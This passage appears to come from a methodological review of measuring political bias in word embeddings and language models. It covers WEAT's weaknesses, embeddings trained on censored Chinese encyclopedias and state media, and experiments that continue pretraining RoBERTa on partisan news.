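| Averaged BERT | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.33, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.48, 0.52 |

The word2vec vectors captured almost nothing about similarity, so their WEAT scores mean little. Scores from the other three embeddings also differed. For religion in the conservative articles, the score was 0.44 with further-trained BERT and 1.18 with the frequency-agnostic method. Across all the tests, excluding word2vec, switching algorithms changed the score by an average of 0.31, while switching from liberal to conservative articles changed it by only 0.15.

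Averaged BERT did best on word similarity, yet its liberal and conservative scores never differed by more than 0.04. The liberal and conservative articles may contain similar stereotypes. But both sets of vectors came from the same BERT model, which had already learned most of its English elsewhere, and this could make them alike whatever the articles contained. A word-similarity test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures knowledge of general English, not sensitivity to a particular set of articles.

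Further training reshapes a model's vector space, so association scores can change even when the bias has not, according to *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026). This could partly explain the gaps between the further-trained BERT models.

### Which sign counts as agreement

Spliethöver and colleagues make two incompatible statements about what the WEAT scores should be. They write that they expect positive scores from liberal articles and negative ones from conservative articles. But they then judge each algorithm by subtracting the liberal score from the conservative one, and treat a difference of +4 as the best possible result. Under their stated expectation, the most extreme scores would be +2 for liberal articles and −2 for conservative ones, a difference of −4.

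The subtraction probably shows what the researchers meant. With the word lists in their usual order, a positive score indicates a familiar stereotype, such as associating men with careers, and the researchers later describe lower liberal scores on gender and religion as roughly what they expected. If so, nine of the twelve comparisons go in the expected direction, the largest by 0.40. On the opposite reading, only three do, and plain word2vec, with a difference of −0.60, becomes the best method for religion.

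A target of 4 makes little sense on either reading. One side's articles would have to contain the strongest possible stereotypes and the other side's the same stereotypes fully reversed, which nothing in the psychology predicts.

### Small corpora, rare words and missing words

Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that word2vec failed because they had too little text. Corpus size does affect how well word2vec performs. Sahlgren and Lenci (2016), in *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models*, trained skip-gram word2vec on growing portions of one web corpus and tested it on MEN, one of the two similarity lists in the news study. The correlation was 0.12 with 1 million words, 0.27 with 10 million, 0.53 with 100 million and 0.67 with 1 billion. A plain table of PMI values did better than word2vec on the two smallest portions, with 0.21 and 0.40. *Comparative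 study of LSA vs Word2vec embeddings in small corpora* (2016) found that word2vec beat LSA, an older matrix method, at about 10 million words but did much worse with less text.

Corpus size alone can't explain scores near zero. The skip-gram word2vec models that Spinde and colleagues trained on HuffPost and Breitbart scored 0.71 and 0.59 on MEN. The liberal set in the later study had nearly three times as many articles as the HuffPost set, but the model trained on it scored 0.04, below what Sahlgren and Lenci obtained from a million words. The published settings (a window of five words, five passes through the text and vectors of 300 numbers) are ordinary. An error in preparing the text or running the test seems more likely than a general weakness of word2vec on news, since the word2vec models that Rozado and al-Gharbi trained on much larger outlet archives performed about as well on standard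 tests as popular ready-made embeddings.

Embeddings can represent rare words poorly even when trained on a large corpus. With a billion words of training text, Sahlgren and Lenci's skip-gram model averaged 69 out of 100 across five tests for the most frequent words, but 19 for words that occurred 728 times or fewer. Bias tests often use names, which vary widely in frequency. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) computed WEAT scores from social media posts in different US metropolitan areas. The scores correlated closely with other measures of racial hostility, but only because of how often the names appeared. In a political version of the test, a party leader's surname may appear thousands of times and a new senator's only a few dozen, and this gap in frequency may cause some of the difference between their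 scores.

Other words have no vector at all, because Word2vec learns vectors only for words in its training text. Researchers drop these words from the test. If different words are dropped for two outlets, the outlets are in effect measured with different tests. BERT avoids this by building unfamiliar words from smaller pieces, but no algorithm can correct a list that leaves out the words one side usually uses. Spliethöver and colleagues point out that liberal outlets may write "immigrant" where conservative ones write "alien", so a list with only one of these words will miss much of what the other side's outlets write about the group.

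### Choosing words for a political axis

Word lists are harder to choose for politics than for gender, because English has pairs such as "she" and "he" but few words that are Republican or Democratic by definition. Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020), in *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, tried to adapt a measure of gender bias to politics. They collected tweets from 576 accounts of presidential candidates and members of Congress, looked at the words each party used most, and proposed 28 word pairs. They kept 20, after discarding six pairs that contained phrases, such as "gun rights" and "gun control", and two that contained words missing from the tweets.

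The remaining pairs include "hoax" and "investigation", "invasion" and "immigration", "fox" and "cnn", "mcconnell" and "pelosi", and "red" and "blue". Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose direct opposites. Some pairs are rival names for the same thing, and others name parallel things, such as two television channels. "Hoax" and "investigation" are not opposites in the way "he" and "she" are, so the difference between their vectors reflects much besides party. The words "illegal", "fox", "globalist" and "blacklivesmatter" each appear in two pairs, which gives them extra influence on the axis.

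The researchers also describe the list as specific to US politics in 2019. News from 1995 contains no "obamacare" or "trumpcare", and Mitch McConnell and Nancy Pelosi led their parties in Congress only for a time. The list uses "red" for the Republicans, but outside the United States the color often stands for the left. Building an axis for almost any other country or period would therefore require a new list of pairs.

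Gordon and colleagues trained a separate embedding for each of six groups of politicians and computed

Direct Bias = (1/n) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

Here g is the political axis, the sum runs over n words w, and c sets how strict the measure is. The axis is the first principal component of the pairs, the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. The Republican presidential candidates had by far the highest score, 0.97, which the researchers attribute to Donald Trump's tweets.

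That group was also by far the smallest, with four accounts and 3,821 tweets, compared with 495,036 tweets from Democratic members of the House. Even at 50 words a tweet, the four accounts produced less than 200,000 words. If c was 1, a score of 0.97 would also mean that nearly every word tested lay along a single line in a space of 100 dimensions. Even a very partisan speaker's vocabulary is not like that, so the vectors had probably barely spread apart because the embedding was trained on so little text.

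The axis itself can also misrepresent the word pairs used to build it. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, built a gender axis in BERT from 25 pairs and found that the directions of the individual pairs hardly agreed. Two unusual pairs largely determined the axis, and removing them produced one that represented the other 23 better. A political axis built from a mixture of television channels, insults and policy names is unlikely to be more reliable than one built from pairs as simple as "man" and "woman". Researchers can check an axis before using it by correlating each pair's direction with it.

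Researchers also choose different word lists for the same purpose. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), which repeats an earlier study of word lists, found that a bias measurement changed when one author's list for a category was replaced with another's. Shuffling which words were paired also made the axes less meaningful.

### How WEAT can mislead

WEAT divides the gap between two groups' average associations by the standard deviation of all the associations, so a smaller gap can produce a larger effect size. Suppose two Republican names each have an association of 0.02 with pleasant words and two Democratic names each have −0.02. The gap is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the effect size is 2, the highest possible. If the Republican names instead have associations of 0.5 and 0.1 and the Democratic names −0.1 and −0.5, the gap is fifteen times as large, but the effect size falls to 1.66.

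The test can also fail to detect bias. If each party has one name at 0.4 and another at −0.4, the averages are equal and the effect size is zero, although every name has a strong association. Schröder and colleagues proved these properties in general and concluded that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but should not be used to measure its size.

Another weakness of WEAT, identified in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023), is that it averages each word's associations before comparing the groups. This discards the variation among those associations and makes the result look more certain than it is. In the paper's worked example, the effect size appeared large, but about 38 per cent of samples drawn from a model with no bias had a score at least as extreme.

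### Repeated runs and margins of error

Word2vec starts training from random values, so two runs on the same articles give slightly different scores. Du, Fang and Nguyen (*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, 2021) measured the effect by training 32 models for each combination of three corpora and two algorithms (word2vec and GloVe). The corpora ranged from 137 million to 527 million words. Most words' gender scores were reasonably consistent between runs, with reliability above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores with low reliability were about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among 10,000 frequent words.

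The researchers also compared three formulas for scoring a word. Across all the words, the formulas' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, but for most individual words they agreed poorly about which gender pairs showed more bias. The choice of algorithm explained 43 per cent of the variation in how well the formulas agreed, and the choice of corpus explained 3 per cent. All three corpora were large, so corpus size may still matter. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) compared three runs of each method and found that WEAT results were least stable for word2vec and most stable for fastText, a related method that also uses parts of words.

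Repeating the training shows how much the random start matters, but not whether the corpus contains enough examples of a word. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, derived a margin of error for GloVe vectors that addresses this. GloVe fits dot products to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, so with the context vectors held fixed, finding one word's vector is an ordinary weighted regression, which supplies its own estimate of uncertainty:

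C_i = σ_i² × [ Σ_j f(X_ij) v_j v_jᵀ ]⁻¹

C_i describes the uncertainty in the vector of word i, and σ_i² is the average squared error left after fitting. X_ij is how often word i occurs near word j, f is GloVe's weight for that count, and v_j is the context vector of word j. Words that occur more often, and alongside more different words, have a larger sum in brackets and a smaller uncertainty.

Vallebueno and colleagues calculated margins of error for bias measures in a corpus of twentieth-century American English. The WEAT score linking men with careers was higher than the score linking men with science, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.11). A measure of bias against Asian surnames showed no significant trend from decade to decade. These results are a reason for caution about the trends that Spliethöver and colleagues found in news between 2010 and 2021, when bias about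 ethnicity and religion appeared to rise. They used one embedding for each year and political side, some trained on fewer than 4,000 articles. Even the margins of error that Vallebueno and colleagues calculated leave out uncertainty from the choice of articles and word list.

A sound comparison of outlets therefore needs tens of millions of words per outlet, and preferably more than 100 million. It also needs several word lists, at least two algorithms and repeated training runs. Researchers should report all the scores and treat a gap between outlets as real only if it is clearly larger than the gaps these choices produce. They should also check the embeddings before measuring bias. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) does this for historical newspapers. It measures how often a misspelt word lies next to its correct form, averaged over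 five runs, and uses such tests to choose a model. Even after these checks, a reliable score may not predict errors in a downstream task.

### A comparison with human readers

The measures can work when researchers take these precautions. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* tests whether people notice the associations that embeddings pick up. The study removed every mention of Italians from a corpus of nearly 700,000 German news articles, then added one of three sets of 347 sentence pairs, which linked Italians indirectly with fear, with admiration or with neither. In the admiration set, one sentence in a pair might mention an Italian actor and the other an actor's admirable performance, but neither would call an Italian admirable.

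They trained GloVe on each version 100 times, because about 300 mentions are too few for a stable vector. The median scores fell in the expected order, from admiration through neutral to fear. Then 1,937 people each read 25 of the pairs and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians. Their ratings mostly followed the same order, and the set they had read explained 16 to 21 per cent of the variation. However, readers of the admiring sentences saw no less fear of Italians than readers of the neutral ones.

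The scores for the admiring and neutral versions overlapped across the experiment's 100 runs, so a researcher who trained each version only once could have ranked them in the wrong order. The experiment covers one nationality and uses sentences that the researchers picked for their associations, so it doesn't show that a political axis would work as well.

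## Embeddings from censored and state-run Chinese text

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) traced how a difference in training text affects word vectors and, in turn, the labels that a sentiment program built on them gives to news headlines. They used word2vec vectors trained on three bodies of Chinese text: the Chinese-language Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, and the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. The Chinese search company Baidu runs Baidu Baike under the country's censorship rules.

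Of these training texts, only the *People's Daily* is news, but state news also shapes Baidu Baike. Under the encyclopedia's rules, pages on subjects such as national leaders and the military may cite only government outlets, including the *People's Daily* and the Xinhua news agency.

### Two encyclopedias and a party newspaper

The Chinese government blocked Wikipedia's Chinese edition on and off from its early years, and has blocked all of it since May 2015. The site lost about 3 million page views a day after the 2015 block. Research on a 2005 block found that contributors outside mainland China also wrote less afterwards, because they had fewer readers. Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu, benefited from the blocks. Its editors must register their real names, and Baidu reviews each edit before publishing it. When Yang and Roberts tried to create pages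 about the June Fourth Movement (the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests) and the activist Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries and was 16 times the size of Chinese Wikipedia, and developers of Chinese language models were increasingly training on it. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) gives a later count of more than 27 million entries against 1.3 million. The gap is much smaller when measured in words. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations*, trained the vectors that Yang and Roberts used. Their corpora contained 745 million words from Baidu Baike, 223 million from Wikipedia and 668 million from *People's Daily* articles dated 1946 to 2017. They used the same settings for all three sets of vectors and converted the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong into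 the simplified characters of the mainland, so script can't explain the differences between the vectors.

### Comparing word associations

Yang and Roberts chose ten categories of political words. They expected Baidu Baike and the *People's Daily* to be less favourable than Wikipedia towards freedom, democracy, elections, collective action (such as protests and petitions) and people the party denounces. They expected both to be more favourable towards social control, surveillance, the party, its leaders and events in its history. For most categories, they picked one representative word and took the 50 nearest words from each encyclopedia's vectors. Three native speakers then removed the unsuitable ones. For historical events and denounced people, they listed names instead.

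Each target word t gets a WEAT association score, s(t), with positive and negative words as the attributes. But where WEAT compares two groups of words within one embedding, Yang and Roberts compared one group of words across two embeddings:

effect size = [ mean of s(t) in Baidu Baike − mean of s(t) in Wikipedia ] / standard deviation of s(t)

Rotating either space doesn't change these scores, but shifting it does. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 2 to every entry gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), which are the same distance apart but have a cosine of 0.92. Yang and Roberts therefore centred each embedding on zero and rescaled its dimensions before measuring anything.

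The study used two pairs of word lists. The first pair came from research on party propaganda, which presents China as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining, so the positive list contained synonyms of stability and prosperity. The second pair came from a general Chinese dictionary of positive and negative words.

Words for democracy scored lower in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia on both pairs of lists, with effect sizes of −0.50 and −0.56. Words for the party scored higher (1.05 and 1.39), as did the names of its leaders (0.59 and 1.17). Words for freedom and collective action scored lower with the propaganda words (−0.62 and −0.66, respectively) but about the same with the general ones (0.06 and −0.09). Baidu Baike placed freedom and protest nearer to chaos than Wikipedia did, but hardly any nearer to negative words in general. The *People's Daily* differed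 from Wikipedia mostly in the same directions.

### Changing only the embedding

For the second stage, Yang and Roberts built sentiment programs that differed only in the vectors they received. The training headlines came from TNEWS, a collection of 73,360 headlines from the Chinese news platform Toutiao. TNEWS covers fifteen subjects, including sport, cars and gaming, but has no category for domestic politics. Native speakers labelled a random sample of 5,000 headlines as positive, negative or neutral. Two people judged each headline independently, then settled any disagreement. Removing duplicates left 4,984 headlines.

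To test the programs on political news, they searched Google News in July and August 2020 for 182 target words and collected up to 100 headlines per word, leaving 12,628 after removing duplicates. They labelled these the same way. Their main results leave out the neutral headlines, because those labels were noisier and the training set was small for a three-way choice. That left 2,642 headlines for training and 9,204 for testing.

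They represented each headline by the average of its word vectors and trained three types of classifier on each of the three embeddings, for nine classifiers in total. They used Naive Bayes, which treats each number in the input as a separate piece of evidence; a support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between positive and negative examples; and TextCNN, a small neural network. TextCNN starts from random values, so they averaged its results over ten runs. They trained all nine classifiers on the same labeled headlines.

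### Equal accuracy and different errors

The choice of encyclopedia made little difference to accuracy. TextCNN, the best classifier, labelled 82.84 per cent of the test headlines correctly with Baidu Baike vectors and 81.60 per cent with Wikipedia vectors, a difference of about 114 headlines out of 9,204. Naive Bayes scored 76.83 and 76.29 per cent, and the SVM 77.12 and 76.68. Judging by accuracy alone, a developer would have no reason to prefer either encyclopedia, except perhaps the slight advantage of Baidu Baike, the censored one.

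Accuracy can hide a political difference because it adds up two kinds of error. Let FP be the number of negative headlines that a program labels positive, FN the number of positive headlines that it labels negative, and n the total. Then

accuracy = 1 − (FP + FN) / n

excess of positive labels = (FP − FN) / n

Suppose human readers call 50 of 100 headlines about protests positive and 50 negative. One program labels 5 of the negative headlines positive and 15 of the positive headlines negative. Another labels 15 of the negative headlines positive and 5 of the positive headlines negative. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but the first labels 40 headlines positive in total and the second labels 60.

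To find such differences, Yang and Roberts subtracted the human label from each prediction and fitted, for each category,

y = α_i + βX + ε

where y is the prediction minus the human label, α_i is a separate baseline for headlines containing target word i, and ε is the remaining error. X is 1 for a program with Baidu Baike or *People's Daily* vectors and 0 for one with Wikipedia vectors. A negative β means that the Chinese state-influenced source made the program less favourable to that category. An asterisk in the table marks a p-value below 0.05.

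| Category | Baidu Baike: Naive Bayes | SVM | TextCNN | *People's Daily*: Naive Bayes | SVM | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.13* | −0.06* | −0.04* | −0.22* | −0.08* | −0.12* |
| Democracy | −0.08* | −0.05* | −0.04 | −0.14* | −0.06* | −0.07* |
| Elections | −0.11* | −0.06* | −0.02 | −0.13* | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Collective action | −0.13* | −0.07* | −0.05* | −0.19* | −0.05 | −0.06* |
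| Denounced people | −0.04* | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.05* |
| Social control | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05* | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Surveillance | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| The party | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07* | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Historical events | −0.04* | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Party leaders | 0.06* | 0.06* | 0.06* | 0.13* | 0.04* | 0.06* |

All 24 estimates for freedom, democracy, elections and collective action are negative, and all six for party leaders are positive. Embeddings trained on the *People's Daily* usually moved the labels further than those trained on Baidu Baike, most clearly for freedom.

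The size of these shifts is harder to state because Yang and Roberts do not say which numbers they used for "positive" and "negative". If positive is 1 and negative is 0, the TextCNN estimate of −0.12 for freedom means 12 fewer positive labels per 100 headlines. If negative is −1, the same estimate means 6 fewer, because each changed label moves the average by twice as much. For Baidu Baike, the TextCNN shift on freedom is only 4 or 2 headlines per 100, depending on the coding.

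β also doesn't show which program is closer to human judgement. Both programs score the same headlines, so the human label cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, and β is the difference between their average predictions. With two possible labels, one of the programs must be wrong whenever they disagree. But Yang and Roberts give accuracy only for the whole test set, so a negative β for democracy could mean that Baidu Baike's program scored the headlines too low or that Wikipedia's scored them too high.

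Ordinary validation would not have caught the problem. The researchers held back a fifth of the TNEWS headlines to check TextCNN during training. TextCNN labelled 92.64 per cent of these everyday headlines correctly with the *People's Daily* vectors, against 90.29 per cent with Baidu Baike and 89.65 per cent with Wikipedia. A developer who chose an embedding by that test would have picked *People's Daily*, which moved the labels on freedom the most.

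The results for TextCNN, the best classifier, are less certain than the table suggests. When Yang and Roberts put the neutral headlines back, its accuracy fell to about 61 per cent with either encyclopedia. Its Baidu Baike estimates for freedom, democracy and collective action shrank to −0.03, −0.02 and 0.00, and none was significant. The *People's Daily* estimates for freedom (−0.05) and democracy (−0.06) remained significant, as did the favourable shift for party leaders with both sources. Results from the two simpler classifiers changed much less. The p-values also don't account for variation between word2vec runs, because the study used one pretrained set of vectors for each body of text.

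### The Tsai Ing-wen headline

The programs disagreed on headlines such as "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does". Tsai was then Taiwan's president. Human readers and Naive Bayes with Wikipedia vectors labelled the headline positive, but Naive Bayes with Baidu Baike vectors labelled it negative.

The Chinese original contains the words for both democracy and freedom, and it divides into about eleven words. A simple scoring rule shows how two of them could decide the label. Suppose that each word contributes a sentiment value and the program averages them, and that the other nine words add up to 0.2 with either embedding. If "democracy" and "freedom" are each worth 0.5 with Wikipedia's vectors and −0.3 with Baidu Baike's, then

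Score with Wikipedia = (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 11 = 0.11

Score with Baidu Baike = (0.2 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 11 = −0.04

These values are invented, and Naive Bayes combines evidence in a more complicated way. In the real program, the other words also had different vectors, including "Taiwan", "Hong Kong" and Tsai's name, and any of them may have changed the result. Deleting the words one at a time and scoring the headline again would show which mattered. The labels and the type of classifier were the same in both cases, so neither caused the disagreement.

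Baidu Baike's program sometimes matched the human readers when Wikipedia's did not. Wikipedia's program labelled a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture as positive, while Baidu Baike's program and the human readers labelled it negative. On a headline about "communist tyranny" and the Korean War, only Baidu Baike's program differed from the human readers, labelling it positive.

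### Categories that did not fit

Surveillance headlines showed no significant difference with any classifier, although the word associations had predicted one, with an effect size of 0.73 on the general word list. Words for the party had the largest difference of any category in the first stage, yet Baidu Baike moved the labels on party headlines by only 0.01 to 0.03. Freedom showed no difference on the general list but a clear one in the headlines. Association scores therefore poorly indicated how much the labels would change, even with the same vectors and target words.

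The choice of words may explain some of this. The surveillance list includes "data collection", "reconnaissance satellite" and "surveillance equipment", which appear in technical news where the state's view of itself hardly matters. The list of historical events includes the Long March, which the party celebrates, the June Fourth Movement, which it censors, and the Cultural Revolution, so opposite effects could cancel out. Yang and Roberts write that the null results do not go against their expectations, but one does. They had expected Naive Bayes with Baidu Baike vectors to be more favourable to historical events, and it was slightly less favourable (p = 0.04).

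Some word associations were the opposite of what was expected for people the party denounces, such as the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo and the Hong Kong activist Joshua Wong. Baidu Baike was more favourable to them than Wikipedia on the general list (effect size 0.50), but less favourable on the propaganda list, as expected (−0.91). The *People's Daily* was more favourable than Wikipedia on the propaganda list (0.44) and almost level with it on the general list (−0.06).

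Yang and Roberts suggest that censorship had left too little text about these people for their names to acquire strong associations. For two-thirds of the 18 people they checked, Wikipedia had more pages linking to the person than Baidu Baike did, despite being far smaller. Missing text could reverse a result as well as weaken it. Wikipedia can describe a dissident's arrest and imprisonment, and the words for these are negative, so a name that hardly appears in Baidu Baike may look more positive by comparison. Missing text is a better explanation for Liu than for the Gang of Four, who are on the same list, because the party's newspaper denounced them at length in the late 1970s.

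Yang later developed the idea that repression removes useful training text. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang reports an experiment with Chinese data in which AI censored less accurately when there had been more earlier censorship. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix this, but text from freer countries helped.

### Differences other than censorship

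The main experiment isolates the effect of the embedding but not the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias also differ in size, contributors and subjects. Yang and Roberts accept this, and point out that censorship influences who becomes an editor and what editors know, so nobody can say what Baidu Baike would have contained without it. They regard Chinese Wikipedia as the closest available approximation of an uncensored Baidu Baike.

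Corpus size is the least convincing alternative explanation. Vectors from a smaller corpus contain more random error, but random error would not make a program score protests more negatively and party leaders more positively. The *People's Daily* corpus is also about as large as Baidu Baike, and its vectors differed from Wikipedia's in the same directions as Baidu Baike's did.

A more serious difficulty is that an encyclopedia written mostly by mainland residents could differ politically from one written largely by people elsewhere, even without censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, gives one reason to expect this: mainland China has about 60 times Taiwan's population, so its perspective would dominate Chinese-language text with or without censorship. Missing pages are not clear evidence of censorship either. Citizen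 Lab's *Who's the Boss?* (2013) matched thousands of Chinese Wikipedia articles with their counterparts on Baidu Baike and a second mainland encyclopedia, and discusses how hard it is to identify censorship on sites that many people write and oversee.

Fast Company Middle East reported that the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven editors of Chinese Wikipedia for coordinating to favour a pro-Beijing viewpoint. If such editing affected the training text, it would have reduced the measured differences between the two encyclopedias. Yang and Roberts do not call Wikipedia neutral, and they doubt that anyone could define an unbiased attitude towards democracy.

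The *People's Daily* text also covers a different period. It begins in 1946, so its vectors for "freedom" and "election" combine early Cold War usage with usage from the 2010s, and some of its larger shifts could come from old articles. Training embeddings on recent issues alone would test this. Using equal amounts of text about the same subjects from both encyclopedias would remove two of the other differences. Headlines about apolitical subjects would also have been a useful control, since the researchers expected political differences in all ten of the study's categories.

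The cause matters less to someone choosing an embedding, because either way the program built on Baidu Baike would treat news about protests less favourably than the one built on Wikipedia.

### State media in the training text of language models

Waight, Roberts, Yang and four colleagues later studied how state media reaches large language models in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training, for documents that shared runs of five words with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matches, which made up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the collection, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24 per cent.

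Counting only pages from state outlets' own sites gives a much lower figure. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that these sites supplied 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in another web collection. The collections differ, but republication probably accounts for part of the gap, because a party article copied to a commercial site no longer carries a state outlet's address. A developer who removed official sites from a training set would therefore keep many of the copies.

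State media supplied a far larger share of pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8 per cent in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. These figures include broadcasters with editorial independence, and about 59 per cent of the Uyghur state-media pages came from state-controlled outlets. Among state-media pages in English, the share from state-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The researchers attribute the steep rise at the end of that period to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. The share of state-controlled news in a dataset can therefore grow even if those outlets don't publish more.

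Waight and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of state media. They further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the raw text of state-coordinated Chinese news, a step called continued pretraining. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

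*The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (Princeton SPIA, 2026) reports that training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect than training on state news. The encyclopedia study lacked this kind of comparison, in which both versions began as the same model and were trained on Chinese text. Some of the difference may still reflect subject matter, since state news covers the government more than most web pages do. Other researchers have used continued pretraining similarly with partisan news from the United States.

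The rest of the evidence concerns finished commercial models, whose training text is secret. In a blind comparison, nine annotators judged a model's Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 75.3 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries where one language dominates, models answering in the national language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The team ran the original audits in 2023 and 2024, and has since found the same contrast between Chinese and English answers in newer models.

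Differences in translation could affect comparisons of this kind. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoided this problem by asking the same questions, with the same wording, in simplified and traditional characters. It found signs of censorship bias in every model tested. One of its tools was a classifier that distinguishes censored from uncensored text. According to a summary by Lantern, the classifier was trained on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia, so it may have learned other differences between the two encyclopedias, though it was 91 per cent accurate on separate news articles. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) found that most models answered questions about regional vocabulary correctly more often in simplified characters, so some gaps between the scripts reflect the amount of training text rather than its politics.

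Companies can also add political restrictions to a model after training it on text. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 per cent of the questions, while the others refused at most 2.8 per cent. The country where a model was developed made far more difference than the language of the question, which suggests that rules imposed on Chinese developers matter as well as training text. Companies don't train word2vec to refuse questions, so Yang and Roberts did not have to separate the effects of the training text from those of later restrictions.

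## Experiments that train language models on partisan news

A more direct way to test how news affects a model is to train copies of it on different text and keep everything else the same. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using partisan news and social media from the United States. They first measured how the text changed the model's answers to a political questionnaire. They then trained the copies to detect hate speech and misinformation, and compared their errors.

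### One starting model and six bodies of text

The main model was RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT. Feng and colleagues put together six corpora of similar size, one for each combination of source (news or Reddit) and leaning (left, centre or right). The news came from an existing collection sorted by AllSides ratings. For Reddit they used published lists of left-wing and right-wing forums, with non-political forums as the centre. They ran a hate speech classifier over the text and removed what it flagged, to avoid creating hateful models.

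The researchers then continued pretraining each copy of RoBERTa on one corpus. For the detection tasks, they used the original RoBERTa and the four left and right copies, and gave all five the same labelled examples and settings.

Feng's experiment isolates the effect of the corpus better than a comparison of ready-made embeddings does. Yang and Roberts compared Chinese embeddings that were each trained from scratch on corpora of different sizes. Feng's copies all started with the same knowledge of English, so a difference between the left and right copies must come from the added text or from chance in training. The difference could come from subject matter rather than slant, since left-wing and right-wing outlets also cover different subjects.

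In the second stage, Feng and colleagues built no detectors from the copies they had trained on the centre corpora, which would have been a useful control. Comparing a partisan copy with the original RoBERTa therefore mixes the effect of partisan text with the effect of extra training in general. Comparing the left copy with the right one avoids this problem.

### Scores on a political questionnaire

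The questionnaire was the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements. It converts a person's levels of agreement with the statements into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from liberal to conservative. Both scores run from −10 to 10.

RoBERTa can fill in a blank but can't answer questions, so the researchers gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and took its ten most probable words for the blank. They added up the probabilities of the words expressing agreement, did the same for those expressing disagreement, and used the larger total as the answer. A gap of more than 0.3 between the totals counted as strong agreement or disagreement.

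Left-wing text generally moved the model towards the left and liberal ends, and right-wing text moved it the other way. The largest reported move came from left-wing Reddit text, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most moves were small. On average, news changed the social score by 0.64 and the economic score by 0.90, while Reddit changed the social score by 1.60 and the economic score by 0.61. Feng and colleagues suggest that news affected economic values more because it often reports on economic issues, and that Reddit affected social values more because political arguments there are more often about culture.

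These averages are hard to interpret because moves in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out. Left-wing Reddit alone moved the social score by 6 points, so the average size of the move over the three Reddit corpora should be at least 2, but the figure given is 1.60. If the news average has the same problem, 0.64 understates how far a single news corpus moved the score.

The researchers also tried to make a more extreme model by adding text and training for longer. The economic score stayed near the centre, and the social score changed somewhat but did not approach either end of the scale. The researchers warn that other methods might succeed.

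Finally, they split each corpus at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump became president. Most copies trained on the later text were further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text. Contrary to the expected pattern, the copy trained on later right-wing Reddit text was further left on economics than the earlier one.

Growing polarisation would explain the general trend, but the later Reddit corpora were also larger. The left-wing corpus had about 238,000 posts from before the date and 558,000 from after it, while the right-wing corpus had about 375,000 from before and 558,000 from after. The earlier period also includes the whole 2016 election campaign.

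### What the questionnaire measures

The scoring method can turn a tiny change in probability into a different answer. Suppose the words of agreement have a total probability of 0.26 and the words of disagreement 0.24, so the test scores the model as agreeing. If continued pretraining moves 0.02 from the first total to the second, the test scores it as disagreeing. But if the total for agreement fell from 0.9 to 0.7, a much larger change, the test would still score the model as strongly agreeing.

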